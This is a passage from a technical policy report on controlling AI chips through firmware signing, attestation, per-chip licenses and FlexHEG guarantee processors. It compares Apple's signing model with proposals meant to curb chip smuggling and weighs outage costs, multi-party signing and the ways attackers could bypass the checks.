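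Nvidia organizes these manifests by product and version. Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* gives the example NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, where GH100 is the chip design in the H100 and 535.104.05 is the driver version. The same public catalogue also covers firmware for network cards and switches, according to a wiki page at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). For a given version, the catalogue returns the same manifest for every H100, whereas Apple's signing server issues each ticket for one phone.

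Nvidia's privacy notice says the company collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity and certificates to provide its attestation service. Those records could help find smuggled chips, since a GPU sold to a company in one country might be attested from an address in another. But a smuggler who uses the GPUs for private work has no reason to have them attested, and one who wants an attestation can hide the address behind a proxy.

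### Withdrawing an Nvidia version

Nvidia can withdraw approval of a driver or VBIOS version by revoking the certificate that signed its reference measurements. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* calls a revoked version "no longer usable" and tells the user to install an unrevoked one.

"No longer usable" means that the firmware fails the attestation check. Suppose a GPU is running firmware version 7, and Nvidia revokes that version after finding a serious flaw. The next time a customer checks for revocation, the attestation fails, although nothing on the GPU has changed. A careful customer would then withhold their data, but the GPU can still run jobs for anyone who doesn't ask for an attestation.

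Unlike closing a signing window, an Nvidia revocation affects chips already running version 7, but only where somebody checks for it. It therefore works well on a cloud company that wants to keep the hospital's business, but has no effect on an owner who trains a model on private data and has no outside customers.

Nvidia's attestation documents don't specify whether the GPU itself would also reject firmware version 7 after an update to version 9. The GPU would need an anti-rollback counter to do that, and even with one, a GPU on version 5 could still install version 7.

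### Fuses in Caliptra

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors and AI accelerators. The CHIPS Alliance (2024), an industry group for open chip designs, published the first version of the specification in March 2024, and version 2.0 followed in July 2025. Caliptra's documents describe rollback protection much more precisely than Nvidia's attestation documents do.

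The design stores permanent settings in fuses, tiny elements that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The CHIPS Alliance's notes on the Boot ROM list these among others:

| Fuses | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor key hash | 384 | Identifies the keys whose signatures the chip accepts |
| Key revocation, elliptic-curve keys | 4 | Cancels individual signing keys |
| Key revocation, LMS keys | 32 | Cancels keys for a signature method meant to resist quantum computers |
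| Firmware security version | 128 | Sets the oldest firmware the chip accepts |
| Anti-rollback disable | 1 | Turns off the version check |
| Device secret, in obscured form | 512 | Helps give each chip its own identity |

As on Android phones, the chip rejects firmware whose security version is lower than the one it has stored. If each increase burns one fuse, 128 fuses allow 128 increases, enough for one a month for more than ten years. The key revocation fuses let a vendor revoke a compromised signing key without replacing the chip, but it can't do this often for elliptic-curve keys, which have only four bits.

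A single fuse disables the version check. According to the CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, a chip with this fuse set accepts firmware with a lower security version and stops burning version fuses. The specification says only development and manufacturing devices should have it set. An owner who wanted to run old, flawed firmware would have a reason to burn this fuse, and nobody could reverse the change. A chip maker therefore has to make sure that owners can't write to it on a finished product.

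The same document mentions another version field, which chips already pass along but neither of the two firmware processors currently checks. A chip can therefore enforce less than a list of its fuses suggests.

Caliptra turns the device secret into an identity with a method called DICE. At each stage of startup, the chip combines its current secret with the measurement of the next piece of firmware:

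next secret = derive(current secret, measurement of the next firmware)

Two chips with the same firmware get different secrets because their starting secrets differ. If somebody changes the firmware on one chip, its next secret changes too, so the altered firmware can't sign as the original. Nvidia uses a related scheme in its BlueField-3 networking chip. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the chip's certificates contain hashes of its hardware configuration and firmware.

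None of this ties the firmware's signature to an individual chip. A chip maker can sign one file for a million Caliptra chips, as with Nvidia's packages. Each chip could then prove which firmware it has and refuse versions older than its fuses allow, without contacting the chip maker.

### Who counts as the owner

Caliptra also makes room for the company that buys the chip. The CHIPS Alliance's specification describes checking two signatures on the firmware, one from the vendor and one from the owner, with equal weight:

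firmware runs only if the vendor's signature and the owner's signature are both valid

A large cloud company could use this to choose which of the vendor's versions its own machines may run. If the vendor signed ten versions, the company could add its signature only to the newest, and an intruder in the data center couldn't install the other nine. The company would have something like Apple's signing list for its own fleet. But the second signature doesn't restrain the owner, who can sign an old version too.

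OpenTitan, an open design for separate security chips that Google helped start, gives the chip's owner a larger role. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the owner signs the bootloader and the kernel. To take over a chip, a new owner needs a file endorsing its keys, signed by either the chip's creator or the current owner.

That rule would stop a thief, who can get neither signature, but not a smuggler who buys chips from a cooperative middleman, because the middleman, as the current owner, can endorse the smuggler's keys. If only the creator could endorse a transfer, every resale would need the creator's approval. OpenTitan's designers had no reason to require that, since they wanted owners to control their own hardware.

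### Apple's own AI servers

Apple has extended its per-chip approval to AI servers, but only its own. Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests to Apple's AI features that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It began in 2024 on servers with Apple's own processors. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes server hardware with a Secure Enclave and the same secure boot technology as an iPhone.

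A PCC server reports what software it runs, and it runs only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that specific server. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nothing can add to it while the server is running. The approval uses Image4, the same format Apple uses to sign firmware for its devices. Apple's PCC security guide has appendices on the format of an Image4 manifest and on building a release from an Image4 ticket, according to the guide's 2026 contents as recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' web pages.

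That last step matters because each ticket is for one server, but a public record has to describe software that many servers share. Apple calls the conversion "canonicalization." Presumably it removes the parts that differ between servers, so that every server with the same software matches the same entry.

Apple publishes the measurements of all PCC code in an append-only log, and nobody can remove an entry without detection. Before an iPhone sends a request, it obtains attestations from some of the servers and compares their measurements with the log. It encrypts the request's key only for servers that match, so a server running unlisted software cannot read the request.

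Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or when a relevant update is available, whichever is sooner. Outsiders can therefore know that a version exists for up to three months before they can examine it. The log still makes it hard for Apple to run special software in secret, as people feared it might have to in the San Bernardino case.

Each server also has a certificate for keys that depend on its Secure Enclave's secret. Apple takes detailed images of the server's parts before sealing it and checks the hardware again when it reaches the data center. An outside observer monitors this process. Apple (2026) also published a report in which the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's statement about its controls over the process from May 2025 through April 2026. Such checks are easier for Apple than for a chip vendor because Apple never hands the servers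 to a customer.

Independent researchers have confirmed part of the design. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple devices and found that it validates the servers' attestations. They could not compile Apple's source code to check whether it matches the programs in use, because Apple has released only part of it and its builds aren't reproducible.

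They also found two gaps in how PCC checks the tokens that entitle a device to use it. Apple's published source code verifies the signature on one kind of token, but the servers accepted tokens with the signature blanked out. Another kind is supposed to work only once, but the researchers could reuse the same token, for a total of two to five uses. Neither gap let outsiders in without a valid token. Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the checks.

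A matching log entry doesn't prove that the software behaves well, either. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small imitation of PCC with two approved programs that processed photographs. Both passed the same attestation and log checks and returned identical files for all 27 test photos. One also kept about 48 kilobytes of data from each photo, enough to reconstruct a small version of it almost perfectly. The experiment didn't test Apple's real servers, but it shows that attestation identifies a program without establishing what the program does. Likewise, regulators couldn't tell from a GPU's reported driver and VBIOS versions whether it was training a forbidden model.

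### Apple's software on Nvidia GPUs

In June 2026, Apple announced that Private Cloud Compute (PCC) would also run on Google's servers. Nvidia says these servers use its Blackwell GPUs in Confidential Computing mode. Apple doesn't make any of the main chips in them, so it can't rely on its own Boot ROM to check signing tickets.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several substitutes. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so breaking Nvidia's alone should not be enough. Apple's devices trust only software Apple has approved. The company said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

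On Nvidia's hardware, even Apple relies on a report and on its devices' refusal to send data. That refusal is a strong sanction against a server that exists only to answer iPhones, but it wouldn't stop a smuggler who supplies both the GPUs and the data, because the smuggler doesn't need anyone else's device to trust those GPUs.

The table shows which features exist today. "Control" means the chip itself enforces the rule, and "reporting" means someone else has to act on the result.

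| Feature | Type | Nvidia data center GPUs | Caliptra design | PCC on Apple's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs only signed firmware | Control | Present | Present | Present |
| Secret key unique to each chip | Basis for both | Present | Present | Present |
| Attestation of running firmware | Reporting | Present | Present | Present |
| Published reference measurements | Reporting | Present, by version | Left to the chip maker | Present, in an append-only log |
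| Withdrawal of a version already in use | Reporting | Partly present, where somebody checks | Left to the chip maker | Partly present, if devices stop accepting it |
| Refusal of older firmware by the chip's own counter | Control | Unclear | Present, unless a fuse disables it | Unclear |
| Firmware approval for one particular chip | Control | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Vendor's approval needed for each installation | Control | Absent | Absent | Present |
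| Chip stops working unless the vendor renews its approval | Control | Absent | Absent | Apparently absent |

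## Designs for per-chip licenses on AI accelerators

No AI accelerator in use today needs a renewable license to keep running, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Researchers have designed several that would. The general method, called offline licensing, gives each chip a signed license that lets it operate for a limited time or amount of work. The chip slows down or stops when the license runs out. "Offline" means the chip checks the license itself and needs no connection while it works.

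An ordinary remote off switch would not stop a smuggler. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains that the owner controls what information reaches a chip and can block any stop signal. A chip that needs a steady supply of licenses to keep running stops if the owner blocks all incoming information.

James Petrie has published two detailed designs. The first, from 2024, would add a license check to existing chips through a firmware update. The second, from 2025, would build thousands of separate checks into the circuits of future chips.

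### A license check in firmware

In Petrie's firmware design, a license is a small signed file that names one chip, has a license number, and allows a set number of clock cycles. His example allows 10^15 cycles. At an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second, a chip would use that up in 7.7 days.

After the chip has checked its firmware at startup, it does the following:

1. It looks in its permanent memory for an unused license.
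2. It checks that the license is for this chip, that its number is higher than any used before, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the regulator's signature is valid. If no license passes, the chip refuses to compute and asks for one.
3. If a license passes, the chip records its number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 1.

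Petrie chose clock cycles because every chip can count them and they track running time closely. The design only turns chips on or off, so it needs no information about what they are computing. Chips probably have several clocks, and the firmware could compare them to catch tampering with one.

The rising license number serves the same purpose as Apple's nonce, but the chip doesn't have to generate anything for each request, so a regulator can issue several licenses in advance. The owner of a data center with no internet connection could email a list of chip numbers to the regulator and carry the licenses in on a disk.

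This convenience also lets owners stockpile licenses. The licenses have no date, so an owner who had saved a year's worth could keep running their chips for a year after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for an attestation that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing new ones.

The chip also has to store the highest number used so far where the owner can't lower it. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds left. If each license burned one fuse, 100 fuses would allow one license every 18 days over five years. A chip without suitable memory could instead generate random data at each startup, like Apple's nonce, and send it to the regulator to sign, but this would require contact with the regulator at every startup.

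Under this design, a chip that loses power also loses whatever was left of its current license's allowance, because it has already marked that license as used.

An owner could avoid the license check by running firmware that predates it. Petrie relies on an anti-rollback counter to prevent this, and quotes an Nvidia product brief that lists rollback protection for one version of the H100. But the counter helps only after the chip has installed the new firmware. For chips already sold, Petrie proposes legally requiring the update, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. None of these measures would reach chips that have already been smuggled, because smugglers have no warranty to lose and have already broken the law.

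The regulator doesn't have full control either. Its public key is part of the firmware, which the chip maker signs. The chip maker could release firmware with a different key or with no license check, and the chips would accept it. A court could therefore bypass the regulator by giving the chip maker an order like the one Apple received in the San Bernardino case.

In April 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, and that existing chips might support licensing within a year. Petrie warned that the estimate was rough because the details of AI chips are not public. Two years later, existing chips still did not support licensing. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* states that licensing cannot be retrofitted to chips that lack certain firmware.

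A license check could be worth having even if some attackers can bypass it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats firmware features of this kind as a supplement to export controls, meant to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. By that standard, a check is still useful if a few skilled attackers can defeat it on a few chips, but not if anyone can copy a method for defeating it on thousands of chips.

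### Thousands of checks on one chip

The firmware design has a single check, so an attacker who gets past it has the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of small circuits called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each controls some simple but essential piece of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each also runs its own license check:

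1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its piece of the chip doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner passes them to the authorizer, which could be a regulator.
3. The authorizer signs a license for each nonce and sends the licenses back.
4. The block checks the signature and the nonce. If both are right, it increases its allowance by a set amount.
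5. Every operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block shuts off its piece of the chip.

If only some blocks have a license, the chip produces faulty results. The circuits that carry nonces and licenses around the chip need little protection, because each block's security does not depend on anything outside the block.

The blocks would take up little space. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, at roughly four transistors per gate, and the other parts are much smaller. Petrie rounds the total to 40,000 transistors. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

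10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 percent

Computer security usually favors the attacker, who needs to find only one way in. Petrie argues that embedded blocks reverse this, because the attacker has to defeat a huge number of them without damaging the chip. If an attacker has a chance q of defeating any one block, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of defeating all n blocks = q^n

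Even an attacker who succeeds 99 percent of the time would defeat all of 1,000 blocks only about once in 23,000 tries.

The assumption of independence is reasonable for attacks that physically alter one circuit at a time. It fails for a mistake in the design, because every copy of the block has the same mistake. Apple reused one piece of faulty USB code in seven generations of chips, and a single exploit worked on all of them. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block on each chip:

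| Kind of block | How it recognizes an old license | What it stores | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main design | Random nonce | A public key | |
| No random numbers | Block number plus a counter | A counter with about 2,000 one-time bits, for five years of daily licenses | A faulty random number generator |
| Shared secret key | Random nonce | A 256-bit secret key | Quantum computers that can break public-key signatures |
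| No cryptography | Random nonce that selects 50 secret bits | 10,000 secret bits | Any break in the cryptography |

The last kind works like a very long password that the block requests in pieces. Each license reveals 50 of the 10,000 bits, so 100 licenses over five years reveal at most half. An attacker who had recorded them all would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in an average request and have to guess the rest. Petrie calculates that 2^25 guesses at one a second would take about a year. This looks too optimistic, because some requests would cover mostly bits the attacker knows. If every wrong guess brought a new request, the average chance of success would be (3/4)^50 per guess, or about 1 in 1.8 million, and the expected time would fall to a few weeks, though using more secret bits would fix this.

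The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret private project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That comes to $100,000 per chip, so blocks that cost more than this to defeat would be good enough. A harder case is a government that attacks the chips openly and may have had people inside the company that made them. The attacks he considers include running work on parts of the chip that no block controls, causing electrical faults, editing circuits and sabotaging the design before manufacture. Nobody has built the chip, so his countermeasures are untested against real attackers.

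### Nonces, keys and the identity of the chip

The embedded design avoids the mistake that let jailbreakers choose an iPhone's nonce, because the main kind of block makes a new random number for each license and has no stored seed for the owner to set. Like the iPhone 5s, though, the design depends on that number being truly random. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each would have a billion random number generators, and some would surely be defective.

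The authorizer could find many of the bad ones by storing every nonce that owners submit and checking for repeats, as Apple could have done. Five years of nonces for those million chips would fill about 58 terabytes, a modest amount of storage for a regulator.

The public key is part of the chip's wiring, like the code in Apple's Boot ROM, so nobody can replace it. The chip maker therefore can't change the regulator's key by signing new firmware, but nobody can repair the chips if a thief gets the matching private key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage.

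The license in the main design contains no chip number, only a response to the nonce, and the authorizer can't tell which chip a random nonce came from. A company with 1,000 approved chips in its data center and 1,000 smuggled ones elsewhere could therefore send in nonces from the smuggled chips and claim that they came from the approved ones. The authorizer could limit the company to 1,000 chips' worth of licenses, but it couldn't control which 1,000 chips ran. Blocks that combine a block number with a counter would solve this, as would an attestation sent with the nonces.

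### The signing load

Every block needs its own license, so the authorizer has a lot to sign. In a footnote, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licenses per block per day:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 = 2 billion licenses a day

2 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 23,000 licenses a second

2 billion × 365 × 5 = 3.65 trillion licenses in five years

The footnote gives the five-year total as 36 trillion nonces, about ten times the correct figure of 3.65 trillion. Petrie uses the total to estimate the chance that a new nonce matches an old license, so the error makes his design look slightly worse than it is. The correct chance is about 1 in 10^26, rather than 1 in 10^25. Even the chance of any repeat among all the nonces is only about 1 in 50 trillion if the generators work properly.

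The footnote's calculation uses 1,000 blocks per chip, but the figure of 0.5 percent of chip area is for 10,000. The load grows with the number of blocks, so with 10,000 on each chip the authorizer would have to sign about 230,000 licenses a second.

A few ordinary servers can produce 23,000 signatures a second, but demand would surge after a power cut, because all the blocks on a chip go back to zero when the chip loses power. A data center with 100,000 chips would need 100 million new licenses before it could resume full operation. At 23,000 a second, that would take 72 minutes, even if the authorizer served nobody else. An iPhone, by contrast, restarts with its stored ticket, so it adds nothing to Apple's load.

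An authorizer could borrow the idea behind Apple's ticket and put one signature on a list of all the nonces from a chip, which would reduce the load from 23,000 signatures a second to 23. Each block would then need extra circuitry to check that its nonce was on the signed list.

The nonces also have to leave the data center. A thousand of them take up 16 kilobytes, close to Petrie's estimate of about 10. He notes that operators of sites kept offline for security may object to sending out even this much, since someone could hide stolen data in it.

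### A ticket and a license compared

| | Apple's ticket | Firmware license | Embedded block license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | ECID | Chip number | None in the main design |
| Nonce | One from the phone | None, but the license number must rise | One from each block |
| What the issuer signs | ECID, nonce and permitted measurements | Chip number, license number and allowed clock cycles | A response to the nonce |
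| Expiry | None | When the chip has used the allowance or loses power | When the block has used the allowance or loses power |
| Contact with the issuer | At each installation | Before the stored licenses run out | At each power-on and each renewal |
| Who holds the key | Apple | One or more regulators, though the chip maker signs the firmware | A regulator or a group |
| Effect of refusal | The phone keeps working but can't install that version | The chip halts after its last stored license | The chip halts when the allowance runs out |

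Apple's firmware signing differs from a per-chip license mainly in how it affects a device that already works. A phone keeps running after Apple closes the signing window for its version. If its ticket were a license good for one week of use, a phone in constant use would stop within a week unless Apple renewed the license.

Apple's ticket specifies which firmware a device may run, whereas Petrie's two licenses let a chip run without specifying its firmware. The 2024 proposal from CNAS would use a security module on the chip to check both the license and the firmware. A later CNAS paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), lists forced updates as one of the purposes of licensing. An issuer could require proof that a chip has the latest firmware before renewing its license, and so retire a flawed version that is already running.

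The price is dependence on the issuer. A chip that receives no new license can't tell whether the issuer has refused it or the network is down. Therefore

time a chip survives an outage = time it keeps running after a refusal

If licenses last half a day, a refused chip stops almost at once, but a day-long failure of the signing service also stops every legitimate chip. A month's reserve keeps legitimate chips running through an outage of several weeks, though a stolen chip can also run for weeks. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. A chip with embedded blocks that loses power during an outage would still be unable to run, whatever reserve it had.

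A chip that is refused a license could slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a plan from the research organization RAND in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1 percent of its normal performance. A smuggler with 10,000 such chips would have the computing power of 100 licensed ones. Ansari reports that RAND compared this with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that controls access to features built into a chip. Customers already accept some licensing in hardware, though Intel's version exists to sell features and doesn't have to resist a government.

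### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

A license under either of Petrie's designs lets a chip do any kind of work. Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, would also let a chip enforce rules about what it computes. The British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part report on FlexHEG, published in 2025.

Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which can measure the chip's work, sign statements about it, and block whatever breaks its rules. It could require a license only for training runs above a certain size. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the chip's secret keys and can also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The guarantee processor doesn't control this mechanism, so that nobody can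 trigger it remotely.

The guarantee processor could also make the firmware itself expire by requiring an update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and stopping the chip if the update didn't arrive. The people in charge could shorten the interval in an emergency or lengthen it in quiet times.

When a license or a set of rules expires, the chip could fall back to a baseline that always permits some harmless work, such as computing in small clusters or running approved AI models. The paper compares this to a bill of rights, because it limits the power of whoever issues the licenses. But an owner who is content with the baseline has no reason to install updates to it, so a loophole in it might stay open permanently. Apple's global signatures for Macs have the same weakness.

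FlexHEG protects the chip with a single enclosure, which Ansari considers easier to harden physically than thousands of embedded blocks exposed across a chip, but the enclosure is also a single point of failure. Passing all of a chip's data through another processor could slow the chip down, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much. The enclosure is also unproven. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against tampering by well-funded attackers, possibly including governments, among the problems that still need research.

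Expectations for on-chip checks have also become more modest. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) said these checks would remove the need for central chip registries and human inspections. A year later, Petrie and colleagues expected an international system to need both, at least until people trusted the hardware.

### Splitting the power to sign

Whoever holds the license key can shut down every chip that depends on it, and anyone who steals the key can run all of those chips. Most of the designs therefore allow several signers. In the firmware proposal, Petrie suggests that a license might need signatures from every regulator on a list, or from two-thirds of them. CNAS would let both governments and companies take part. Petrie and colleagues describe rules under which a license needs signatures from one government, a majority of them, or all of them.

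If a license needs m signatures from a group of n parties, a thief has to steal m keys. The number of parties that can block all licenses by refusing is

n − m + 1

For a group of five, this gives:

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief needs | Parties that can block all licenses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures thus protects better against theft but worse against a shutdown. If all five are required, theft is hardest, but any one government could stop every chip by withholding its signature. If one is enough, no government can shut down another country's chips by itself, but each can license whatever it likes at home. A majority rule is the obvious compromise, since it takes three of the five to do either kind of damage.

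A rule that several parties must approve licenses has to cover firmware too. In Petrie's firmware design, even if five regulators shared the license key, the chip maker could override them alone by signing new firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) closes this gap for FlexHEG by having the guarantee processor accept an update only if enough parties on a fixed list have approved it. An approved update could also change the approval rules, so a group large enough to pass one update could use it to exclude the other parties from approving later ones.

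*Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a license design with two processes that run at different speeds. A group decides online, fairly rarely, how much computing to permit and signs a license for that amount. The chip then measures its own use offline and stops at the limit. A committee could handle the first process slowly, but machines would have to issue 23,000 separate licenses a second, following a policy that the signers had agreed on beforehand. An intruder who could change that policy could get unauthorized licenses signed without stealing a key.

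Ansari found no prototype of shared control over training runs and rates the idea as speculative. Nobody has settled how to choose the signers, how to manage their keys or what to do when one of them doesn't answer. If licenses last half a day, even a slow reply from one signer could stop a data center.

### How soon a license could matter

Ansari rates hardware off switches above shared control, but still classes them as plausible mechanisms that lack a working prototype. Petrie's designs also need help from chip makers, and the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund notes that Nvidia opposes "kill switches" in its products.

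Even with a willing chip maker, new hardware would take years to have an effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG to all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, they estimate that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chip makers began in January 2027, chips without FlexHEG would stop being useful for the most advanced work between late 2030 and late 2034, but would remain useful for less demanding work.

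The estimate assumes that the stock of AI chips keeps growing as fast as it has. If growth slows, new chips will take longer to outnumber the old ones. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a wave of data center construction, so they also looked at faster routes, such as replacing a data center's network cards with versions that act as guarantee processors, or changing the firmware on existing chips. Both are less secure, because an attacker can more easily separate an added part from the chip, and existing chips were not built to resist tampering by their owners.

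*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends working on simple offline licensing in parallel with FlexHEG. That seems sensible, because the regulator's side of the system would be nearly the same for both. Petrie designed the firmware licenses so that later hardware could use the same format and approval process. A regulator could learn how to register chips, issue licenses and handle outages while license enforcement on the chips was still weak.

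However, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) acknowledges that much of the world's computing power will remain outside any such system until the old chips wear out or become obsolete. Apple had the same problem on a smaller scale with phones sold before it introduced the nonce.

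## Which parts of Apple's model carry over to AI chips

Apple approves the same firmware versions for every phone of a given model, whether the phone is in Malaysia or China, so it can run its signing service without knowing who owns a phone or where it is. A regulator who used licenses to enforce export controls would have to approve chips still in a Malaysian data center and refuse identical chips smuggled on to China. Apple has never needed to make that distinction, so regulators can't learn how to make it from Apple's record.

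### A richer attacker

CNAS describes a smuggler who bought 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, put them in a data center there for inspectors to see, and then sent them to China. Setting up a shell company online takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, but US officials can take years to uncover one. If those chips had needed licenses, the shell company could have kept requesting them, and the requests might have looked normal.

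Smugglers can also spend far more than jailbreakers could. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with the CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise, cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise warns that such estimates are very uncertain, because nobody knows what share of the smuggling investigators detect. An exploit costs about the same to develop whether it unlocks one chip or a million. If it cost $10 million (an invented figure), that would add about $4,200 to each of 2,400 chips, or $22 to each of 450,000. Smugglers could afford either amount, because the chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

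Apple's method is harder to apply to AI chips. CNAS warns that commercial security features of this kind are not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware, and would need significant hardening. Apple's jailbreakers were often hobbyists who published what they found, so Apple learned what to fix, but a chip smuggler would keep any flaws secret.

### Fewer chips, but owners who can disconnect

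Signing licenses for AI chips would be easier than signing iOS updates because there are fewer chips than phones. If there were 10 million AI chips and each renewed one license a week, the issuer would have to sign about 17 licenses a second, compared with about 165 tickets a second for Apple if 100 million phones installed a new iOS release within a week. Designs that require a separate license for each of thousands of circuits on a chip would lose this advantage. AI chips are also expensive enough, and kept together in large enough groups, that a regulator could afford to register each one.

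Honest data centers are mostly easy to reach too. Nvidia offers its customers Fleet Intelligence, a free tool for checking the identity and location of their GPUs. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia reported that the tool covered over 100,000 data center GPUs. Operators can therefore keep many chips in contact with the vendor, but these GPUs belong to customers who cooperate, and there are less than a quarter as many of them as the estimated number smuggled in two years.

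A smuggler can keep AI chips disconnected from the internet. Few people would want an iPhone that never went online, but a cluster can train a model without an outside connection once its owner has loaded the data. A ticket like Apple's can't stop such a cluster once it is running, so only a license that expires could.

### Useful life and the value of an update

AI chips become outdated quickly, which helps the defender. Petrie and Aarne estimate that older chips remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Seven of the eleven Apple chips with a public Boot ROM exploit lasted at least 3.9 years before the exploit appeared. Secret exploits may have come much earlier, but a lock that holds for four years is a more realistic goal than one that holds for ten. Outdated chips can still do less demanding work, so later exploits would still be a problem, though a smaller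 one.

Updates are a less reliable way to bring GPUs back to the manufacturer's signing server than iPhones. Most iPhone owners want updates, for new features and because apps eventually stop supporting old versions, so Apple can count on most phones to contact its server again. Some GPU owners also have a reason to update. For example, the H100 owners on Nvidia's forum needed newer firmware to use Confidential Computing. But a smuggler who trains models on private data has no customers to reassure, and any update might bring a new restriction. Nvidia could put pressure on such owners by making new drivers incompatible with old firmware. They could keep using the old driver, but they would fall behind on AI software.

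### The cost of an outage

Apple's July 2026 stoppage affected only people who needed a restore that day, but an outage in a licensing system could stop chips that were working normally. If a data center rented out 100,000 chips for $2 an hour each (an invented price), a day without licenses would cost it $4.8 million in revenue.

Small faults could be expensive too. A large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips that have to keep in step, so one stopped chip can hold up the rest. Suppose each renewal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. In a run on 10,000 chips, the chance that at least one fails at each round of renewals is

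1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63 percent

Spare licenses stored on each chip would prevent most of these stoppages, though a refused chip could use them too.

### A smuggled cluster that never updates

Suppose the 2,400 smuggled chips in the CNAS case run firmware version 5, and the vendor has since released versions 6 to 9. The new owner trains models on private data and never installs an update.

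First, if the vendor had adopted Apple's tickets, closing the signing window for version 5 would affect only chips whose damaged firmware had to be reinstalled, since every chip would already have its ticket. If that happened to 1 percent of the chips in a year (again an invented figure), 24 chips would need a new ticket, and the server would issue each of them one for version 9 because it can't determine where they are. If the vendor knew the chips' identification numbers and refused them individually, the owner would lose those 24 and keep the other 2,376.

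An anti-rollback counter does nothing here, because it stays at 5 on chips that never install newer firmware. The counter is useful mainly for supporting a license. If the chips had shipped with firmware that checks licenses and a counter set to match, the owner couldn't avoid the check by installing older firmware.

An expiring license is the only one of the three that can stop the cluster. But the shell company can keep requesting licenses until the issuer learns that the chips have moved, so

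working time after smuggling = time until the issuer finds out + time covered by stored licenses

The table assumes that each chip has 30 days of stored licenses and 3.3 years of useful life left, the middle of Petrie and Aarne's range. The last column compares the smuggler's cost with that of a legal buyer who paid the same price.

| Issuer finds out after | Chips keep working for | Share of useful life | Cost per day of use |
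|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 37 days | 3% | 33 times as high |
| 180 days | 210 days | 17% | 5.7 times as high |
| Never | 3.3 years | 100% | The same |

The case for remote refusal rests on the first two rows. A buyer who expects a smuggled chip to stop working within months will pay much less for it, so refusal can deter smuggling that nobody would have caught. Apple's Activation Lock similarly deters thieves by making a stolen phone less valuable. The last row shows how much this depends on detection, because a license can be used only against smugglers whom somebody has already found.

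None of this would affect the chips that smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025, which don't check licenses.

### Finding out where a chip is

The leading way to detect a moved chip is to time a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a server at a known place sends the chip a message, or ping, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

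distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

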